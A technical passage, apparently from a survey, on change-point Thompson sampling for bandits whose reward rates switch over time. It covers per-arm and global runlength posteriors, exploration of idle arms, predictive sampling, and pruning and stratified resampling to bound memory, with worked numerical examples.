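Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, show that the exact update always splits into two parts. The agent either adds the new reward to what it already knew, or starts again from the prior with that reward as its only datum. Its new belief is a weighted average of the two results, and the weight on starting again is

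$$\frac{mS}{1+mS}, \qquad m = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad S = \frac{P(\text{reward} \mid \text{fresh start})}{P(\text{reward} \mid \text{current belief, no switch})}$$

S is their measure of surprise. In the two-arm case, the first 0 from A had probability 0.5 after a fresh start and 0.186 if there had been no switch, so S was 2.7 and the weight on starting again was 0.23. Had A paid a 1 instead, S would have been 0.61 and the weight 0.06. (Liakoni and colleagues use the same order as Fearnhead and Liu. In Adams and MacKay's order, runlength 1 has weight 0.9 × 0.23 = 0.207.)

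The weight on starting again therefore rises smoothly with the surprise, with no threshold to cross.

### Does this avoid false alarms?

Mellor and Shapiro say in one sentence of their conclusion that a Bayesian approach avoids the difficulties of handling false alarms, but none of their experiments isolates this benefit. The claim can be judged partly by how a false alarm affects an algorithm that, unlike theirs, raises alarms.

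Hartland, Baskiotis and colleagues (2007), in *Change Point Detection and Meta-Bandits for Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, describe Adapt-EvE, which runs a variant of UCB and a statistical test on the rewards of the arm that currently looks best. The test adds up the differences between those rewards and their average, and raises an alarm when the total drops by more than a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but slower detection of real changes. If the algorithm restarts after every alarm, a false alarm forces it to relearn everything.

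After an alarm, a "meta-bandit" treats the old learner and a fresh one as two arms and plays whichever seems to earn more. After 1,000 steps, it keeps the better learner and deletes the other.

Global-CTS continually makes a similar comparison, but among many candidate starting points instead of two, and it judges them by how well they predicted the rewards, not by how much reward they collected. Suppose that an arm has had a success rate of 0.8 over 1,000 plays, and that γ is one in ten thousand. After seven failures in a row, the posterior gives a recent switch more than half the weight. Even if the arm's rate never changes, the chance of such a streak somewhere in 10,000 plays is about one in ten. After a streak like this, the agent wrongly turns to other arms on roughly half of its steps, but it keeps the old counts. The next success has probability 0.8 under the old run and only 1/9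 under a run of seven failures, so it reduces the weight on a recent switch to below 20%, and a second success reduces it to about 6%.

So the claim holds in the sense that the agent never makes an irreversible mistake, at least while it keeps the old hypothesis in memory. But it still explores unnecessarily, and there is still a trade-off between reacting quickly and reacting wrongly, which γ now controls. If γ were ten times smaller, the agent would need to see one or two more failures in a row to consider a switch equally likely. γ is easier to reason about than an arbitrary threshold because it represents an assumption about how often the world changes, but someone still has to choose its value.

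Alami, Maillard and Féraud (2020), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay*, point out that the runlength recursion "performs no detection at all" and call the analysis of its false alarms an open problem. To obtain a guarantee, they change the weights and add an explicit restart rule.

### Averaging the draws instead of picking one

Three years earlier, the same three researchers had proposed a different way to use the runlength posterior. Alami, Maillard and Féraud (2017), in *Memory Bandits*, keep the weights and counts of Global-CTS but change how the agent chooses. For every arm, it draws a rate under each hypothesis, not just under one, and averages the draws by weight:

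$$\bar\theta_k = \sum_r w(r)\,\theta_{k,r}, \qquad \theta_{k,r} \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha_{r,k}, \beta_{r,k})$$

Global Switching Thompson Sampling with Bayesian Aggregation (Global-STS-BA) plays the arm with the highest average Beta draw across the runlength hypotheses. It takes more computation than Global-CTS. With three arms and 1,000 hypotheses, Global-STS-BA makes 3,000 Beta draws per step, while Global-CTS picks one runlength and makes three draws.

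Alami, Maillard and Féraud (2018), in a poster also titled *Memory Bandits*, omit the probability of the latest reward from the formula for the newest hypothesis's weight. Code written from the poster would give that hypothesis too much weight, for example 0.18 instead of 0.1 when γ = 0.1 and the latest reward had probability 1/2.

The argument for averaging is that it removes sampling noise. In Global-CTS, the agent bases each choice on one randomly drawn runlength. During a stable stretch, it sometimes draws a short runlength and, for that step, ignores nearly everything it has learned and plays a bad arm. Soon after a switch, it may draw a long one and act on outdated counts. With averaging, an unlikely runlength has only a small effect on the choice. Alami and colleagues (2017) plot the weights for a three-arm bandit that switches at steps 25 and 49, and after each switch the weight moves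 to the hypothesis that began there. The average is then close to a draw from the right hypothesis. In their experiments, the averaged version also compared favourably with Global-CTS.

What they call noise is also the exploration, however, and averaging removes some of that too. The average has the same mean as the agent's belief but less spread. If two hypotheses have equal weight and under both the arm's rate is uniform between 0 and 1, then the belief is simply uniform, with variance 1/12. The average of two independent uniform draws has variance

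$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \tfrac{1}{12} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 \tfrac{1}{12} = \tfrac{1}{24}$$

This changes how often the agent plays each arm. If the other arm is known to pay 0.8, the uniform arm is better with probability 0.2, so Global-CTS plays it on 20% of steps, while the averaging agent plays it on 8%.

The two hypotheses in this example agree about the arm, so merging them would leave the agent's belief unchanged, but it would double the variance of the average. With averaging, the agent's behaviour therefore depends on how many hypotheses it lists as well as on what it believes. For example, if the agent has neglected arm B for 500 steps, all runlengths from 0 to 500 have the same Beta(1, 1) counts for B. When the weight is spread over many of these runlengths, B's average stays close to 1/2, although the agent knows nothing about B.

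In the two-arm case with γ = 0.1, the averaging agent would play B with a probability of about 3% after the first five plays, 15% after the first reward of 0 and 52% after the second. The probabilities for Global-CTS were 13%, 32% and 49%. So the averaging agent explores less while A looks better, but it is about as likely to play B once the estimates cross.

Averaging also loses the guarantee that no arm goes untried forever. Global-CTS has this guarantee because it draws the empty runlength with probability γ at every step, and then each arm is equally likely to win. Under averaging, the empty run can shift an arm's average by at most γ, far too little to get an arm with a long poor record chosen again. This matters little when all arms switch together, since a switch that improves B will usually show up in A's rewards as well. It would matter more if B could improve on its own.

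In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) simulated two arms with fixed average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that favoured the worse arm. When they shrank the posterior's standard deviation to 0.3 of its correct value, the agent mostly played the worse arm and had higher regret over 100 steps than with exact draws. Making the posterior 4.5 times too wide also raised regret. They prove that a small but persistent error in the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to the number of steps. They also prove that for some kinds of error, including the too-narrow posterior in their simulation, a small and shrinking share of random plays prevents this.

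Those results concern fixed rates and errors that last for the whole run, so they don't show how well averaging works when the arms switch. But the shrinkage can be as large as in their simulation. After the second 0 in the two-arm case, the averaged draw for A has a standard deviation of 0.09, about a third of the correct 0.25. The shrinkage is greatest when several runlengths are plausible, as they are just after a surprise, and fades as one hypothesis gains most of the weight.

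## Arms that switch independently, and the problem of arms not being played

When each arm switches on its own, a single runlength can't describe them all. Arm A may have kept its reward rate for 5,000 steps while arm B's changed 20 steps ago. Mellor and Shapiro's Per-Arm Change-Point Thompson Sampling (PA-CTS) therefore keeps a separate runlength posterior for each arm.

The agent's full belief covers every combination of runlengths, which for three arms with 500 runlengths each means 125 million combinations. But the arms' rates and switches are independent, and each reward depends on one arm only, so the belief splits into a product:

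$$P(r_1,\dots,r_K,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K \mid D) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(r_k \mid D)\;\text{Beta}(\theta_k;\,\alpha_{r_k,k},\beta_{r_k,k})$$

Three arms then need 1,500 weights, each with two counts. That makes 4,500 numbers, compared with 3,500 for Global-CTS. One step goes like this:

1. For every arm, the agent draws a runlength from that arm's own posterior, then a reward rate from the Beta counts for that runlength.
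2. It plays the arm with the highest draw and sees the reward.
3. It updates the played arm's posterior with the usual recursion.
4. For every other arm, it multiplies each weight by 1 − γ and gives the remaining γ to a new runlength of zero with Beta(1, 1) counts.

Drawing each arm's runlength separately is exact here, because one arm can keep its old rate after another has switched to a new one. It would be wrong under global switching, where all arms switch at once.

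The reward prediction cancels out of the last step because a reward from A is equally likely whatever B's runlength is, so it multiplies all of B's weights by the same number. B's posterior therefore changes only with time. In the two-arm case of the previous section, with γ = 0.1, A's two failures raised the Global-CTS estimate for B from 0.38 to 0.45. Under PA-CTS, the estimate rises from 0.39 to 0.41 regardless of A's rewards.

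### What the agent believes about an idle arm

Suppose the agent last played B n steps ago. Every idle step multiplies the weights that B had at that point by 1 − γ, so together they now hold $(1-\gamma)^n$. The rest of the weight sits on runlengths that began after the last play. These contain no rewards from B, so their counts are all Beta(1, 1). The belief about B's rate is

$$P_n(\theta) = (1-\gamma)^n\,P_0(\theta) + \left[1-(1-\gamma)^n\right]\text{Beta}(\theta;\,1,1)$$

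where $P_0$ is the belief right after the last play. With γ at one in ten thousand, 1,000 idle steps move about 9.5% of the weight back to the prior. The table shows what this does to an arm with 200 successes in 1,000 plays, while the best arm has a well-established rate of 0.8.

| Idle steps | Weight on a fresh start | Estimated rate | Standard deviation | Chance of playing the arm at this step |
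|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| 316 | 3.1% | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.23 | 0.13 | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.39 | 0.27 | 13% |

The estimate hardly changes over the first thousand steps, but its spread grows tenfold, which causes the arm to be played again. The last column is a fifth of the weight on a fresh start, because a uniform draw exceeds 0.8 one time in five and a draw from the old record almost never does.

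Viappiani (2013) studied the same kind of change in *Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Bandits with Resets*, where "resets" means that the arms' qualities start afresh from time to time. The paper uses simulations to compare a method based on Thompson sampling with other ways of choosing arms.

### Merging the hypotheses that began while an arm was idle

Applying the update literally adds one hypothesis for each step on which B is not played, and all of these hypotheses have identical counts. If the switching rate is constant, the agent can merge them into one without changing its predictions. They make the same prediction for B's next reward, so that reward multiplies their weights by the same factor and changes their counts in the same way. They also have the same chance of ending at any later step. The merged hypothesis means that B has switched at some point since its last play. It leaves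 out the exact time of the switch, which the agent never uses.

A program can therefore leave an idle arm's list alone and store only the step of its last play. To draw a rate for an arm that has been idle for n steps, it uses the stored weights with probability $(1-\gamma)^n$ and otherwise draws from Beta(1, 1). It updates the weights when it next plays the arm. Each arm's list then grows only when the program plays that arm. After 10,000 steps with ten arms, the exact method needs 10,010 hypotheses in total instead of 100,010. This matters even more with a fixed memory limit, since 500 idle steps could otherwise fill 500 places with copies of one hypothesis.

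The merger fails if the hazard varies with the age of a run. Two hypotheses with equal counts but different run ages would then give different probabilities that the run ends at the next step, so the agent would have to track them separately.

### How often the agent retries a neglected arm

Because of the idle update, PA-CTS occasionally returns to a bad arm without a rule that requires it. Methods that detect a change and restart usually have to force such plays.

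A rough calculation gives the frequency. Take a settled arm at 0.2 and a best arm at 0.8. After j idle steps the weight on a fresh start is about γj, so the chance of playing the arm at that step is about 0.2γj. Adding these chances over n steps gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} 0.2\,\gamma j \;\approx\; 0.1\,\gamma n^2$$

which reaches 1 at $n = \sqrt{10/\gamma}$, or 316 steps when γ is one in ten thousand. (The average wait is a little shorter, about 280 steps.) Thompson sampling on the full history would effectively never try this arm again.

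One play doesn't make the agent certain again about whether the arm has switched. After 316 idle steps, the agent gives a switch a probability of 3.1%. A failure lowers this to 2.0%, and a success raises it to 7.4%. After a failure, the reward rate under the switch hypothesis has a Beta(1, 2) distribution, which seldom gives a draw above 0.8, so the chance of playing the arm again at the next step drops from 0.6% to 0.08%. That chance then builds up again much as before.

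If the arm has jumped to 0.95, the first try probably succeeds, and the agent tries it again after roughly 40 steps, then 10, then 3. After three successes, it puts the probability of a switch at one half. Most of the delay therefore comes from waiting for the first try.

Over T steps the agent tries this arm about $T\sqrt{\gamma/10}$ times. The arm is expected to switch S = γT times, so the number of tries is $\sqrt{TS/10}$, which is of order $\sqrt{TS}$. In a run of a million steps with 100 expected switches, the agent tries the arm about 3,200 times and loses roughly 0.6 in expected reward each time.

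With more arms, there are more neglected ones to retry, but the best arm also tends to have a higher rate, which makes each retry rarer. If K arms have uniformly drawn rates, the highest rate averages K/(K+1), and the total number of retries is about $T\sqrt{\gamma K/2}$. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) proves an upper bound on the regret of exact Thompson sampling that grows in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors. It also proves a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm.

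The estimate depends on drawing one runlength per arm. Alami and colleagues extend their averaging method to the per-arm case, with a switching rate for each arm, which gives a very different result. As under global switching, the draws from the many identical fresh hypotheses average out to almost exactly 1/2, so the neglected arm's score climbs slowly from 0.2 towards 0.5 and never reaches 0.8. Merging the identical hypotheses helps only a little, because the weight on a fresh start must exceed 75% before even the highest possible draw can get the arm chosen, and that takes nearly 14,000 idle steps. So an averaging agent would miss an improvement in a neglected arm for as long as its current favourite stayed good.

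### Updating only the arm played

Mellor and Shapiro also made a second version of each algorithm, marked "2", that deliberately leaves idle arms alone. These versions imitate Adapt-EvE, the detect-and-restart method described earlier, which assumes that only a change in the apparently best arm matters.

PA-CTS2 updates the runlength posterior and counts of only the arm that was played. The belief about an idle arm doesn't change, so the chance of retrying it doesn't grow. For the arm at 0.2, a sample can exceed those of the other arms only if it is drawn from a very short runlength, and these have very little posterior weight. If the last play failed, as is likely, the agent would return to that arm after something like 45,000 steps instead of 316. The agent leaves the best arm only when that arm's rewards get worse, and then it chooses among the others based on their old records.

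This suits an environment where the leader usually loses its place because its own reward rate falls, as an advertisement's does when people tire of it. But in the per-arm switching model, a poor arm can become the best one while the leader's reward rate stays the same. That probably explains why PA-CTS2 chose the wrong arm about five times as often as PA-CTS in Mellor and Shapiro's simulation of that model.

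Global-CTS2 still updates the shared runlength posterior after every play, but it changes only the played arm's counts. Each step also creates a new runlength of zero, which needs counts for the idle arms. Mellor and Shapiro copy these from another runlength chosen at random, but don't specify whether more probable runlengths are more likely to be chosen. An idle arm therefore keeps an old estimate even under the hypothesis that every arm has just switched. The algorithm no longer computes the posterior of the global model, and it makes sense only as a way of monitoring the arm that currently looks best.

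### Paying for information that soon expires

The retry formula also makes it possible to quantify Liu and colleagues' objection to Thompson sampling. The agent waits $\sqrt{10/\gamma}$ before retrying an arm, so it retries an arm that switches often sooner than one that switches rarely, even though what it learns about the fast-switching arm goes out of date sooner.

The fourth column of the next table gives an upper limit on the value of retrying a neglected arm once, again with that arm last seen at 0.2 and a best arm that stays at 0.8. It multiplies the chance that the neglected arm has become better by the average improvement in that case, 0.1, and by the average time the arm stays at its new rate, 1/γ steps. This is an upper limit because it assumes that the agent recognises the improvement at once and would otherwise have missed it altogether.

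| Switching rate of the neglected arm | Steps before a retry | Chance that it is now better | Most that the try can be worth | Cost of the try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 316 | 0.6% | 6.2 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.9% | 1.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 5.6% | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 14% | 0.14 | 0.39 |

At the switching rate Mellor and Shapiro simulated, one in ten thousand, retries can easily gain more reward than they lose. At one in a hundred, the gains roughly match the losses at best, and at one in ten, retries reduce the agent's total reward. The objection is therefore correct, but it matters little in the slowly switching environments for which PA-CTS was meant.

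Liu and colleagues' examples lie at the other extreme. In the harder one, the safe coin still lands heads 99% of the time, but there are many other coins, each replaced with probability 0.99 at every step. Only one replacement in a hundred always lands heads, and the rest always land tails. Thompson sampling draws a rate of 1 for any given one of these coins with a probability of only about 1%, but with 500 of them, it draws a rate of 1 for at least one, and so passes over the safe coin, on more than 99% of steps. With enough coins it earns at most 2 cents a step, compared with 99 cents for always tossing the safe one. Liu and colleagues also prove that in examples of this kind Thompson sampling can earn arbitrarily close to nothing while another policy earns nearly the maximum.

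### Predictive sampling

Their remedy, as the previous section mentioned, is to draw future rewards instead of current reward rates. The agent samples a future F, which contains every arm's rewards from the next step onwards, and computes an estimate for each arm k as if F were real:

$$\tilde\theta_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\theta_k \mid D, F\right]$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the arm's current rate and D is everything observed so far. The longer the current rate is likely to last, the more future rewards reveal about it. If it is about to change, they reveal little, and the estimate stays close to the agent's average belief. If the rates never change, an endless sequence of future rewards would determine them exactly, and the method is the same as Thompson sampling.

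In the two-coin example, the risky coin always lands heads or always lands tails, and at each step a new one replaces it with probability q. The new coin is of the other kind half the time, so with probability q/2 the next toss will not match the present coin. The estimate for a long-neglected risky coin therefore can't exceed 1 − q/2, whatever future the agent samples. If the safe coin pays 99 cents, the agent tries the risky one only if q is below 0.02. A direct calculation of costs and gains puts the break-even point at about q = 0.01, so predictive sampling explores slightly too much but is roughly right. Thompson sampling tries a long-neglected risky coin half the time, regardless of q.

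Liu and colleagues derive the size of the effect for arms whose rates drift. At every step, each rate keeps a fixed share of its distance from its long-run average and receives fresh Gaussian noise. Predictive sampling then draws from a distribution with the same mean as Thompson sampling's but a smaller variance. For an arm that has not been played for a long time, the formula can be evaluated with the reward noise and the rate's long-run distribution both having variance 1. Predictive sampling's variance is then 86% of Thompson sampling's if the share is 0.99, 56% if it is 0.9, and 0.5% if it is 0.1.

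Predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling in all the simulated two-arm bandits with drifting rewards, with shares from 0.1 to 0.9. There is less evidence for switching arms. The paper analyses a model that includes Mellor and Shapiro's per-arm switching and allows each arm its own rate, but it reports no simulations of that model. In an example with a safe coin that pays 90 cents, the paper's bounds guarantee that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling only if the risky coin is replaced on more than 85% of steps, which is far more often than one step in ten thousand. Predictive sampling may still win at much lower replacement rates than the bounds can show.

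The method also takes more computation. Liu and colleagues give a fast exact algorithm for Gaussian drift, but none for switching Bernoulli arms. An exact version would have to average over the possible times of the next switch in every future it samples. Like PA-CTS, the method needs a correct model of how the rates change. It also doesn't always account for how long information stays useful. If an arm's rate changes on a fixed schedule and its rewards contain no noise, the next reward usually reveals the current rate exactly, however soon the rate will change again, so the two methods choose the same way on most steps.

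### What Min and Russo make of the objection

Min and Russo accept that Thompson sampling explores in vain when the best arm changes too fast to follow. In their analysis, an agent is limited by how unpredictably the best arm changes, and many switches don't change which arm is best.

Suppose that K arms switch independently, each with probability γ per step. Some arm then switches about every 1/(Kγ) steps. But a switch in an inferior arm matters only if its new rate beats the current best, and a switch in the best arm sometimes leaves it on top. Min and Russo work out that the best arm changes about once every

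$$\frac{K+1}{2(K-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

steps. With ten arms and γ at one in ten thousand, there is a switch every 1,000 steps but a new best arm only about every 6,100. They use this result for a news site that picks from 25 slots, where fresh articles keep replacing old ones. The site can see each replacement, which makes its problem easier than PA-CTS's, but their general bound holds for hidden switches too.

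Changes that all arms share do even less harm. In one of their simulations, two arms' rates combined a fast common fluctuation with slower fluctuations of their own. In a sample run of 1,000 steps, both rates moved constantly, but the best arm changed only five times. Across many such settings, Thompson sampling's regret depended on the speed of the arms' own fluctuations and hardly at all on the speed of the common one. The agent in this test was given a correct model of both fluctuations. PA-CTS doesn't model common changes, and would treat a general rise or fall as a series of separate switches.

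When reward rates change quickly, Min and Russo propose aiming for a target that is easier to learn than the best arm. The idea comes from *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017), which studied cases where finding the best arm loses more reward than settling for a good one. In one version, the agent samples a whole history of reward rates from its posterior and goes through it in order. It keeps its current arm until that arm's rate falls more than a margin D below the best arm's, then moves to the best arm. It then plays whichever arm it holds at the end of the history.

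With D = 0.1, the rate sampled for the neglected arm in the earlier example has to exceed 0.9 instead of 0.8. That halves the chance of a retry at each step and lengthens the wait from about 316 steps to about 450. The agent may also stay with an arm that is up to 0.1 worse than the best. PA-CTS would have to store its past posteriors, because it would need to sample old switches as well as the latest one.

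Neither paper shows which of the two remedies is better for switching arms. Min and Russo's proofs don't cover predictive sampling, whose target depends on the agent's past choices. Liu and colleagues measure regret against a different benchmark, an oracle that sees every future reward but not the current rates.

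## Keeping memory bounded by pruning and particle resampling

The exact recursion adds a hypothesis at every step and never removes one. Under global switching, each hypothesis has a weight and 2K Beta counts, and each reward changes every weight. Step t therefore takes about t hypothesis updates, and a million steps take about 5 × 10¹¹. At a billion updates per second, one run would take about eight minutes. Mellor and Shapiro repeated their simulated runs 100 times, which would take about 14 hours for each algorithm. Memory is a smaller problem, since with three arms the list ends up with seven million numbers, or about 56 megabytes. But the work per step keeps growing, so an agent with a fixed time for each choice will eventually run out of it. (If the agent also has to learn γ, the list grows faster still.)

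At any moment, most of these hypotheses have almost no weight. The agent can delete them by a fixed rule, or it can drop some at random and give the rest more weight to compensate.

### Deleting the unlikely runlengths

Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the longest runlengths from the posterior once their total weight falls below a threshold such as one in ten thousand. This works quickly after a clear switch. If the reward probability of an arm with a long record drops from 0.8 to 0.2, each further play multiplies the odds against the old run by about 2.3 on average. After about 25 plays, the old run's weight is below the threshold, and the agent can delete thousands of hypotheses at once.

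During a stable stretch the rule deletes nothing, because the longest runlength is the correct one and holds nearly all the weight. The list grows until the agent next detects a switch. Adams and MacKay estimate that the average computation per step is about proportional to the expected runlength, while the worst case still grows in proportion to the data. With γ at one in ten thousand, the average is about 10,000 hypotheses, and a million steps take about 10¹⁰ updates, a fiftieth of the number needed for exact inference. But a run with a hundred switches has roughly an even chance of including a gap of more than 50,000 steps between switches, and if the rates never change, the rule saves nothing. Mellor and Shapiro rejected it because it limits memory only in expectation.

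A stricter rule deletes any hypothesis whose own weight falls below a threshold, wherever it is in the list. How much this saves depends on how fast a wrong hypothesis loses weight, and with 0-or-1 rewards that happens slowly. Suppose that an arm's rate p has never changed and that the agent knows it well. Under the hypothesis that the arm switched n plays ago, the agent has to learn p from scratch, so s successes and f failures have probability s!f!/(n+1)!. Under the full history, their probability is about $p^s(1-p)^f$. If s is close to pn, the weight of the wrong hypothesis relative to the full history is about

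$$\gamma\,\sqrt{\frac{2\pi p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p = 0.8 this is almost exactly $\gamma/\sqrt{n}$. If γ is 1 in 10,000, a false hypothesis typically still has a weight of 1 in 100,000 after 100 plays and 1 in 1,000,000 after 10,000 plays. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000,000, the list would therefore grow to around 10,000 hypotheses before many were removed.

A higher threshold shortens the list of hypotheses but can stop the agent from ever detecting a switch. In Adams and MacKay's order of updates, a new hypothesis starts with a weight equal to the switching rate γ, so an agent with a threshold above γ deletes every new hypothesis as soon as it appears. Adams and MacKay's threshold of one in ten thousand is safe when applied to the tail, but it equals the switching rate in Mellor and Shapiro's simulations. Applying it to single hypotheses there would leave no margin against this failure.

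Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Online Changepoint Detection on a Budget*, instead cap the number of hypotheses at L. When a new datum brings the number to L + 1, the algorithm drops the hypothesis with the lowest weight. They tested the method on two streams of a million points whose distribution changed every 10,000 points. It located the changes without error by their measure, while the original algorithm could not handle streams of that length. Accuracy was stable for L of 10 or more.

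A buffer of ten hypotheses works when the changes are obvious, but it can lose the correct hypothesis when they are small. If an arm's mean reward drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the correct hypothesis has less weight on average than a newly created one for about the first 45 plays. With γ at one in ten thousand, it needs about 400 plays to outweigh the hypothesis that covers the full history. A program that always removes the lightest of eleven hypotheses will probably have discarded the correct one long before then, so the agent would have to rely on a younger hypothesis based on less of the evidence.

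*Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes a method that shortens the list to a single runlength, which either grows by one or resets to zero. The reset probability is the surprise-based weight on starting again that Liakoni and colleagues derived. This can work for continuous measurements, because a single reading far from the current average may be almost impossible under the old run. But a single 0-or-1 reward is rarely that surprising. For an arm with a long record at 0.8 and γ at one in ten thousand, a failure gives a reset probability of about 0.025%. An agent that always chose the likelier option would never reset, however many failures followed, and would behave exactly like ordinary Thompson sampling. To notice a switch, the agent needs to keep a second hypothesis, so that evidence for it can accumulate over several rewards.

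PELT, an algorithm that finds the single best way to divide a finished series into segments, permanently discards a candidate switching time once it can prove that the candidate will never be part of the best division. *Inferring Soil Drydown Behaviour with Adaptive Bayesian Online Changepoint Analysis* (2025) examines whether the runlength recursion could use the same idea. The proof needs a constant K that limits how much an extra switch can add to the cost of a stretch of data. When costs are based on the recursion's own probabilities, K is not zero. A constant switching rate γ contributes log((1−γ)/γ) to its size, which is 9.2 when γ is one in ten thousand, and the probability of the data also contributes.

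Splitting n rewards from an unchanged Bernoulli arm into two equal halves makes them less probable by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so that second amount has no limit and no single K works for every stretch. PELT also only has to find the best division, whereas a bandit agent needs the weights of the less likely runlengths too, because they determine how often it explores.

### Resampling down to a fixed number

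A particle filter approximates a probability distribution with a limited number of weighted points, called particles. Here each particle is one runlength hypothesis. Fearnhead and Liu let the list grow to N hypotheses and then cut it to M in a single random step, which they call stratified optimal resampling. Mellor and Shapiro use the same step in all their change-point algorithms. It works like this:

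1. The agent finds the resampling threshold κ, the one number for which $\sum_i \min(1, w_i/\kappa) = M$, where $w_i$ is the weight of hypothesis i.
2. It keeps every hypothesis whose weight is at least κ and leaves that weight unchanged.
3. It draws an offset u uniformly between 0 and κ and goes through the lighter hypotheses from the oldest to the newest, subtracting each weight from u. When u falls to zero or below, it keeps that hypothesis, gives it the weight κ and adds κ to u. Otherwise it drops the hypothesis.

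To find κ, the agent can sort the weights and divide their total, which is 1, by M. If the heaviest weight exceeds the result, the agent sets that hypothesis aside, keeping its weight unchanged, and divides the remaining weight by M − 1. It continues until the heaviest remaining weight is below the result, which is then κ.

The four-reward example from the exact recursion ended with weights of 0.521, 0.072, 0.209, 0.098 and 0.100 for runlengths 4 down to 0. Suppose the agent has room for only three. Runlength 4 has a weight greater than one third, so the agent sets it aside. The other four weights sum to 0.479, and half of that is κ = 0.2396 (from unrounded weights). None of the four exceeds κ. With an offset of 0.1, step 3 goes as follows.

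| Runlength | Weight | Offset after subtracting the weight | Result | Offset carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.521 | not used | kept at 0.521 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.028 | dropped | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.209 | −0.181 | kept at 0.2396 | 0.058 |
| 1 | 0.098 | −0.040 | kept at 0.2396 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | dropped | 0.100 |

The new weights again sum to 1. Different offsets lead to four possible results, shown here with the arm's estimated reward rate for each.

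| Offset | Runlengths kept | Chance | Estimated reward rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.042 | 4, 3, 2 | 17% | 0.416 |
| 0.042 to 0.072 | 4, 3, 1 | 13% | 0.436 |
| 0.072 to 0.140 | 4, 2, 1 | 28% | 0.400 |
| 0.140 to 0.240 | 4, 2, 0 | 42% | 0.440 |

The average of the four estimates, weighted by their chances, is 0.424, the same as the exact estimate from all five hypotheses.

The agent can drop runlength 0, as it does with an offset of 0.1. It then loses only the possibility that the arm switched at this particular moment. It can still consider a later switch, because the recursion creates a new runlength of 0 after the next reward.

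Mellor and Shapiro describe the reweighting in their text, but their pseudocode only deletes the hypotheses that fail. In code written from the pseudocode alone, a light hypothesis would survive with probability w/κ but keep its weight w instead of receiving κ, so its expected weight would be w²/κ instead of w. If γ is 0.0001 and κ is 0.001, each new hypothesis would on average have a tenth of the weight it should, and the agent would be slow to notice switches.

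The method now does a constant amount of computation per step. Fearnhead and Liu give the average as proportional to (M + N + 1)/2, and Mellor and Shapiro state that resampling takes N log N time at worst and N on average. With a limit of 500 hypotheses, a million steps take at most 5 × 10⁸ hypothesis updates, a thousandth of the number needed for exact inference. Under per-arm switching, each arm has its own list of hypotheses and its own κ. If the agent merges the identical hypotheses of idle arms, it only has to resample an arm's list after playing that arm.

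### Why the weights are right on average

A light hypothesis, with weight w below κ, survives with probability w/κ and then gets weight κ, so its expected weight is (w/κ) × κ = w. Heavy hypotheses keep their weights. Resampling is unbiased because it preserves every expected weight.

In Thompson sampling, the agent first picks a runlength with probability equal to its weight, so the chance of playing a given arm is a weighted sum over the hypotheses. Averaged over the random offset, resampling doesn't change that chance, so it makes the agent neither more nor less likely to explore at the next step. The chance is no longer exactly preserved after later rewards, because normalising the weights means dividing by a number that depends on which hypotheses survived. It also changes under the averaging method described earlier, because an average over fewer draws varies more.

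Fearnhead and Clifford (2003), in *On-Line Inference for Hidden Markov Models via Particle Filters*, proved that, among unbiased ways of cutting the list to M, this one has the smallest expected squared error in the weights. A set of lecture slides, *On-line inference for hidden Markov models via particle filters*, goes through the proof. Suppose that a hypothesis with weight w survives with probability p and then gets a new weight c. Making c random would only add variance, so c should be a fixed number, and being unbiased requires pc = w, or c = w/p. The expected squared error for that hypothesis is then

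$$p\left(\frac{w}{p}-w\right)^2 + (1-p)\,w^2 = \frac{w^2}{p} - w^2$$

We now choose the survival probabilities that minimize the sum of w²/p, given that they add up to M and none is above 1. Without the limit of 1, the best choice would be to make each p proportional to w. With the limit, the heaviest hypotheses survive for certain and the others survive with probability w/κ. Any of these others that survive have weight w/p = κ.

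In the worked example the expected squared error is 0.046, compared with 0.220 for ordinary resampling, which draws three hypotheses independently in proportion to their weights and gives each draw a weight of 1/3. Ordinary resampling often draws the same hypothesis twice, and the second copy takes up a place without adding information because its counts are the same. On the well-log data, which are measurements from rock layers in a borehole, Fearnhead and Clifford's filter outperformed two other particle filters by one to two orders of magnitude.

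The theorem covers only unbiased methods. Deleting the two lightest hypotheses in the example and scaling up the other three gives a squared error of 0.028, below 0.046. However, this rule always moves weight from the light hypotheses to the heavy ones, so if the agent applies it at every step, the errors all go in the same direction.

*Efficient Bayesian Inference for Switching State-Space Models* (2010) applies the same resampling to models whose hidden state has several possible values. Each surviving history branches into one copy per value, so the list multiplies at each step instead of growing by one. The threshold appears in that paper as 1/C.

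### What going through the hypotheses in order adds

Fearnhead and Clifford shuffled the low-weight hypotheses before resampling them. Fearnhead and Liu kept them in time order, which also ensures that, for any past time, resampling changes the probability that the last switch came before it by at most κ.

The proof can be pictured by laying the light weights end to end on a line, in time order, and putting marks at u, u + κ, u + 2κ and so on. The agent keeps a hypothesis if a mark falls on its stretch of the line, and no stretch is long enough to contain two marks. For any S, the first S units of the line contain S/κ marks, rounded up or down. Each mark adds κ to the weight the agent keeps, so the total kept there differs from S by at most κ. In the worked example with an offset of 0.1, the largest difference is 0.100, within the limit of 0.2396.

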